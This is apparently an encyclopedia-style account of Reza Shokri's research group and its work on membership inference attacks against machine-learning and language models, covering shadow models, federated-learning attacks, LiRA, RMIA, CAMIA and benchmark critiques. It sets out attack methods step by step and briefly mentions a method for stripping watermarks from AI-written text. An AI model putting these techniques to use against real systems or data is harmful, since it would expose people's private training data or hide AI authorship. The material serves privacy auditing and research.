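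The membership inference paper was one of two to receive the Caspar Bowden Award in July 2018. In NUS School of Computing's *Assistant Professor Reza Shokri wins prestigious award for privacy research* (2018), Shokri correctly used the term precision, saying that an attacker's precision could reach 90% against a baseline of 50%. He called this "a shockingly low level of data privacy".

Shokri lists two other papers with Shmatikov from these years. In 2016, the two worked with Richard McPherson on using deep learning to identify people in blurred images. In 2018, they and several others, including Song, proposed Chiron, a system for private machine learning as a service.

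### What carried over from location privacy

The membership attack follows the same plan as Shokri's work at EPFL: define the attacker, run the attack and measure how often the attacker is wrong. Shokri and his coauthors suggest using the attack as a metric when choosing a model or a service. The expected-error measure still applies. When each guess counts only as right or wrong, an attack with 92% accuracy has an expected error of 0.08, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

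The method of inference had to change, though. The location attacker could calculate probabilities from the rules of the obfuscation, but customers of Google's service didn't even know what kind of model they had. Shadow models let the attacker learn from examples instead of calculating the probabilities.

### Turning the attack on shared updates

Shokri later used membership inference to test the kind of collaborative training that he and Shmatikov had proposed. His collaborators were Milad Nasr and Amir Houmansadr of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who had also worked with him on a defense against membership inference in 2018. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), which they presented at the IEEE symposium in 2019, gave the attacker access to the model's parameters as well as its outputs.

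The team relied mainly on the gradient for a single record, which shows how the parameters would have to change for the model to fit that record better. Training pushes this gradient towards zero for the records it uses, so a small gradient suggests that the record was a member of the training set. They fed the gradients, along with the model's outputs and error, into a neural network that estimates the probability of membership.

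They first tried this on models that other people had already trained. On DenseNet, an image classifier with 82% accuracy on new images, the attack was right 74.3% of the time. The introduction gives 54.5% for an attack that uses only the model's outputs, but the results table gives 67.7%, so the gain from using the model's internals was either about 20 points or about 7. DenseNet classified every training image correctly, so it was overfitted by 18 points, although they present it as a model that generalises well. A smaller network, ResNet, had a similar gap of 16 points, but the attack reached only 64.3% against it. They attributed the difference to DenseNet's size, since it has about 15 times as many parameters.

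For collaborative training, they simulated four participants who sent all their parameters to a server, which averaged them. This is closer to Google's method than to the 2015 design, which used partial uploads and optional noise, so the results don't show how much the 2015 design would have leaked. The attacker also had a large advantage, because he already knew half of the target's training records and could learn from them how to recognise the rest.

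The server identified members of DenseNet's training data with 79.2% accuracy just by watching the updates. A participant, who sees only the combined model, reached 72.2%. On the hospital records, the figures were 66.4% and 62.4%. Updates from late in training leaked the most. On AlexNet, another image classifier, the server's accuracy was 57.4% when it watched five of the first 25 rounds and 85.1% when it watched five between rounds 100 and 300. A model first learns features that many images share and fits the unusual ones only later.

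The 2015 paper had assumed that participants follow the rules and at most try to learn from what they see. Nasr and colleagues dropped that assumption, as Hitaj and colleagues had done. Nasr's active attacker changes the shared parameters so that the model does worse on a chosen record. If a participant's training data contain the record, that participant's next round of training quickly repairs the damage, and otherwise the damage lasts. This raised an attacking participant's accuracy on DenseNet to 76.7%. A server that also cut one participant off from the others' updates reached 87.3%.

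## The research group at the National University of Singapore

At NUS, Shokri set out to turn membership inference into a test that developers could run on their own models, a practice called *privacy auditing*. His lab also studies fairness, robustness and explanations, but auditing connects much of its work.

### Students and graduates

Shokri lists four doctoral students as of December 2023: Jiayuan Ye, Jiashu Tao, Zitai Chen and Yao Tong. His alumni list is more recent and includes two doctoral graduates, Martin Strobel (2024) and Hongyan Chang (2025), so the four students had probably not finished when Chang did. Tao published with Shokri in October 2025, and Ye and Tong did so in 2026. Chen's name is on none of the papers Shokri has selected for his page.

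Ye works mainly on theory. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022), Ye and Shokri studied training with added noise and argued that it should either hide the intermediate models from the attacker or converge much faster. In 2024, Ye, Shokri and two others introduced leave-one-out distinguishability. As Shokri explained in the keynote abstract *Memorization in Machine Learning*, this measures how much a model's predictions depend on whether a particular record was in its training data. The predictions differ most when someone queries the model with that record, as membership attacks do.

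Tong led a 2025 paper on estimating how much of a dataset a developer used for training. Strobel worked with Shokri and Yair Zick on how explanations of a model's decisions can leak private data. Tao's range attacks test whether the training data contained any record within a specified range, rather than one exact record. Chang has written on bias in federated learning and on how making models fair can reduce privacy. In 2025, Chang, Hamed Hassani and Shokri showed how to remove the hidden statistical marks that identify AI-written text without degrading the text, and tested the method on ten marking schemes.

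### Privacy Meter and the trouble with averages

The group's auditing software, Privacy Meter, is open source. NUS's *National University of Singapore’s Professor Reza Shokri Receives Prestigious Asian Young Scientist* (2023) presents Shokri's measures of leakage as a way for organisations to compare privacy-preserving methods. The Location-Privacy Meter had similarly let designers compare location-privacy mechanisms.

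Researchers had usually scored attacks by their average accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that an average doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One attack labels 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members as members, so it is 60% accurate, but 40% of the people it labels as members are not. Another correctly identifies ten members and labels everyone else a non-member. It is only 50.5% accurate, barely better than guessing, but it violates those ten people's privacy.

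Carlini and colleagues proposed judging an attack by the share of members it finds at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this test. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) was ten times more powerful at low false positive rates. It trains many shadow models, also called reference models, some with the record in question and some without it. It then checks which group's errors on that record are more like the target model's. This takes a lot of computation, because the attacker may have to train new models for every record tested.

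### Comparing a record with random others

Shokri's group had been working on the same problem. In 2022, Ye, Shokri and colleagues published Attack-R, which compares the target model's confidence in a record with that of shadow models, and Attack-P, which compares it with the target model's confidence in other records. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) combined the two comparisons in the robust membership inference attack (RMIA). Philippe Liu had been a master's student and research assistant in the lab. The code for both papers is in the Privacy Meter repository.

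For a target model θ, a record x and a random other record z, RMIA computes the likelihood ratio

LR(x, z) = Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)].

The first fraction is how much more likely training was to produce this model with x in the training data than with z instead. The attacker can't compute that directly, but Bayes' rule turns it into quantities he can estimate. Pr(x | θ) is the target's confidence in the right answer for x, and Pr(x) is the average confidence of the shadow models. The attacker repeats the comparison with many z. The membership score is the share of these z for which the ratio is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more. He labels x a member if the score is at least β.

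Suppose the target model's confidence in the right answer for Ana's record is 0.90 and the shadow models' average is 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.5. For Ben's record, the figures are 0.95 and 0.94, a ratio of about 1.01. The target's confidence is higher for Ben's record, but so is every other model's, because his record is easy to predict. If Ana's ratio is at least as high as those of 995 out of 1,000 random records, her score is 0.995. With γ = 1 and β = 0.99, the attack labels her a member, and the expected false positive rate is 1%.

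Ideally, half the shadow models would have x in their training data, and the *online* version of the attack trains them that way. The cheaper *offline* version uses only models trained without x and scales up their average confidence to compensate. These are some of the results on two standard collections of small photos, with the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one non-member in 10,000:

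| Shadow models | Attack | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: members found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | LiRA (offline) | 53.2% | 0.48% | 69.0% | 0.54% |
| 1 | RMIA (offline) | 68.6% | 1.19% | 87.2% | 2.06% |
| 4 | LiRA (online) | 67.0% | 1.38% | 87.8% | 3.64% |
| 4 | RMIA (offline) | 71.0% | 2.91% | 89.8% | 7.05% |
| 254 | LiRA (online) | 72.0% | 3.39% | 91.5% | 10.85% |
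| 254 | RMIA (online) | 72.3% | 4.31% | 91.0% | 11.35% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 50%. With one shadow model and no false positives, RMIA found 0.51% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25% for LiRA.

RMIA's advantage is clear when the attacker can train only a few shadow models. The table in the paper by Zarifzadeh and colleagues doesn't quite support their claim that it beats earlier attacks in every scenario. With 254 shadow models, LiRA had the higher AUC on CIFAR-100. RMIA found slightly more members there with no false positives (7.78% against 7.13%), but the results varied by two or three points between target models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also noted that offline LiRA did much worse in their tests than in its original paper, although they used the original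 code.

As with Shokri's first membership attack, RMIA's positive answers are less reliable when members are rare. If only 1% of the records were members, RMIA with one shadow model on CIFAR-100 would be wrong about roughly a third of the records it flagged, even at this very low false positive rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tests LiRA with members making up at most 10% of the records and with target models trained to avoid overfitting. LiRA was less effective than earlier studies had suggested, and its positive answers could be less reliable. RMIA would need the same test to show whether it performs better than LiRA under these conditions.

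### Do the attacks work on language models?

In 2022, Niloofar Mireshghallah, Shokri and colleagues had some success with language models that fill in missing words. On models trained on medical notes, they raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.90 by comparing the target with a second model. Chatbots use a different kind of model, which predicts the next token and is trained on far more text.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Mireshghallah also co-authored this study. Against the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the attacks had AUCs between 0.511 and 0.558 on the Pile as a whole. Code from GitHub was the only type of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

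Duan and colleagues offered two explanations. Developers usually train large language models on a huge amount of text and go through it about once, so a model has little chance to memorise any one passage. The boundary between members and non-members is also unclear, because texts repeat each other. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few words of a training text could make an attack label it a non-member, even though the private information in it might be intact. Tao's range attacks are one way to deal with this problem.

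Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but they had often used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising a text's date. On one such benchmark, WikiMIA, a classifier that never queried the model had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 83.9% for the best real attack.

The attacks might still have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters, so that they could run LiRA with 128 shadow models per target. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for targets trained for one pass over a suitable amount of text, and reached 0.797 for a model trained for ten passes over its data. Strong attacks can therefore detect membership in language models, but only modestly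 better than chance under normal training.

They also compared LiRA with RMIA on a language model. With four shadow models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, but with 64, RMIA had 0.658 and LiRA 0.678. LiRA also did better with only one or two shadow models, the setting in which RMIA had done so well on images. RMIA is also limited at very low false positive rates because its score is a share of the comparison records. An attacker who wants a rate of one in a million needs about a million of these records.

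The later version of the study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, adds a more worrying result for auditors, that many decisions about individual texts were statistically no different from a coin flip because of randomness in training, even when the attack did better than chance overall. Membership was also a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest in one test, 713 were members, but extracting even the easiest of these with 90% probability would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

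### Watching the model read

In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, including Shokri, tried to extract more information from the target model without training shadow models. Chang did the work as an intern at the browser company Brave and had moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence by the time the paper came out.

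Their attack, CAMIA, uses the loss on each token, which is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. Earlier attacks mostly averaged the losses, which ignores how much the preceding words helped the model predict each token. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* illustrates this with Harry Potter. If a passage has already mentioned the full name, any competent model will predict "Potter" after "Harry". If "Harry" is the only word so far, a confident prediction of "Potter" is better evidence of memorisation.

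The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the model's loss on every token of the text.
2. He computes several signals from the losses, including the average over the opening tokens, how quickly the losses fall and how erratic they are. He also adjusts for repeated tokens, and checks how much the loss drops if he gives the model the same text twice. Unfamiliar texts benefit more from the repetition.
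3. For each signal, he works out what share of known non-members look at least as much like members as this text does.
4. He combines these shares into one score and labels the text a member if the score is low enough.

CAMIA found 32.00% of members at a false positive rate of 1% in a test on arXiv papers with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters. The best earlier attack found 20.11%. CAMIA found 59% more members, though Brave describes the improvement as nearly doubling detection accuracy. The result depends on how the attacker combines the signals, and another method the team tested found 23.91%. CAMIA took about 38 minutes to check 1,000 texts on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 for simple attacks based on the average loss.

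CAMIA's results varied widely with the type of text. With the same model, it found between 33% and 67% of members on GitHub, depending on how the team combined the signals, but less than 8% on general web pages and on posts from the forum Hacker News. Chang and colleagues linked this to overfitting, since the gap between the model's loss on training texts and on new ones was about ten times larger for GitHub. But a simple classifier that used only the words of each text, without querying the model, found 32.12% of the GitHub members, so overfitting may not explain the whole GitHub result.

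The choice of non-members mattered even more. For the main results, the team used non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. On a harder set of arXiv papers, where non-members could share up to 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, CAMIA found only 0.41% of members at the same false positive rate, less than the 1% that guessing would have found. The headline figure therefore applies only to texts that are fairly easy to tell apart.

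*OLMo-Detect* (2026) supports this caution. It compares attacks on two versions of a benchmark, one in which members and non-members come from different distributions and one that controls for this. None of the attacks that work without labelled examples of members was robust to the difference. On a collection of academic papers, the mismatch raised CAMIA's AUC by 0.28, more than half the distance between random guessing and a perfect score. For other attacks and types of text, the mismatch sometimes lowered the AUC, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

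As a remedy, *CheckMIABench* (2026) proposes that developers remove duplicates from all their data together before splitting it into a training set and a held-out set. Its tests use models whose developers have published the training data, its order and intermediate versions of the model. Many developers don't publish these, which is a bigger obstacle for outsiders than for a company auditing its own model, because the company can set aside a random sample of texts before training and use them as non-members. Membership inference is therefore more dependable for the internal audits that Privacy Meter supports than for someone trying to prove that a company used her writing.

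### Beyond membership

Some of Shokri's recent work examines how language models handle private information they receive during use. In 2024, he worked with Mireshghallah, Yejin Choi and others to test whether models can keep such information private, using contextual integrity, a theory that judges a disclosure by whether it suits the setting. His 2025 papers with Microsoft researchers include *The Canary's Echo*, on auditing what AI-generated text reveals about the data used to produce it, and *Minerva*, a test of how well language models use their memory. That year he also worked with Sahar Abdelnabi and others on firewalls for networks of AI agents.

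Two papers from 2026 have little to do with privacy. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to find shortest paths on artificial maps. The models worked well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, made training more stable but didn't extend what the models could solve. Using more computation when answering improved results but didn't fix the failures on long paths.

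The other, with Prakhar Ganesh and Golnoosh Farnadi, concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. They found that models were inconsistent across prompts more than half the time on some tests, including a medical one, and that methods for detecting hallucinations detect inconsistency rather than error.

### Prizes and grants

Since joining NUS, Shokri has won the Caspar Bowden Award and the IEEE Test-of-Time Award for earlier work. NUS has since announced a Test-of-Time Award from ACM CCS, the conference that published his 2015 paper with Shmatikov. The main prize for research by his NUS group is the best paper award at the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Ganesh, a former master's student, wrote that paper with Chang, Strobel and Shokri. It examines how randomness in training affects a model's fairness to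 different groups.

In 2023 he also received Intel's Outstanding Researcher Award, a teaching excellence award from the School of Computing, and an Asian Young Scientist Fellowship. The fellowship gives twelve early-career scientists across Asia US$100,000 each over two years, with a new group chosen every year. Shokri was in the first group, and NUS cited his work on measuring and limiting privacy loss in machine learning.

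The other awards mainly supported future research. NUS (2021) describes the VMware award, despite its name, as a grant programme for recently appointed faculty.

| Research award | Year | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NUS Early Career Research Award | 2019 | Trustworthy machine learning for high-dimensional models |
| Intel Faculty Research Award | 2021 | Privacy-preserving federated learning |
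| Meta (Facebook) faculty research award | 2021 | Privacy audits of machine learning |
| VMware Early Career Faculty Award | 2021 | Private and trustworthy machine learning |
| Google faculty research award | 2021 | Not given by NUS |

Shokri also led a federated learning project, described in AI Singapore's *ESCAI*. He and Li Shiuan Peh, an NUS specialist in low-power hardware, aimed to make joint training private, resistant to attack and more efficient. Their collaborators included Daniel Seng, who works on data protection law at NUS.
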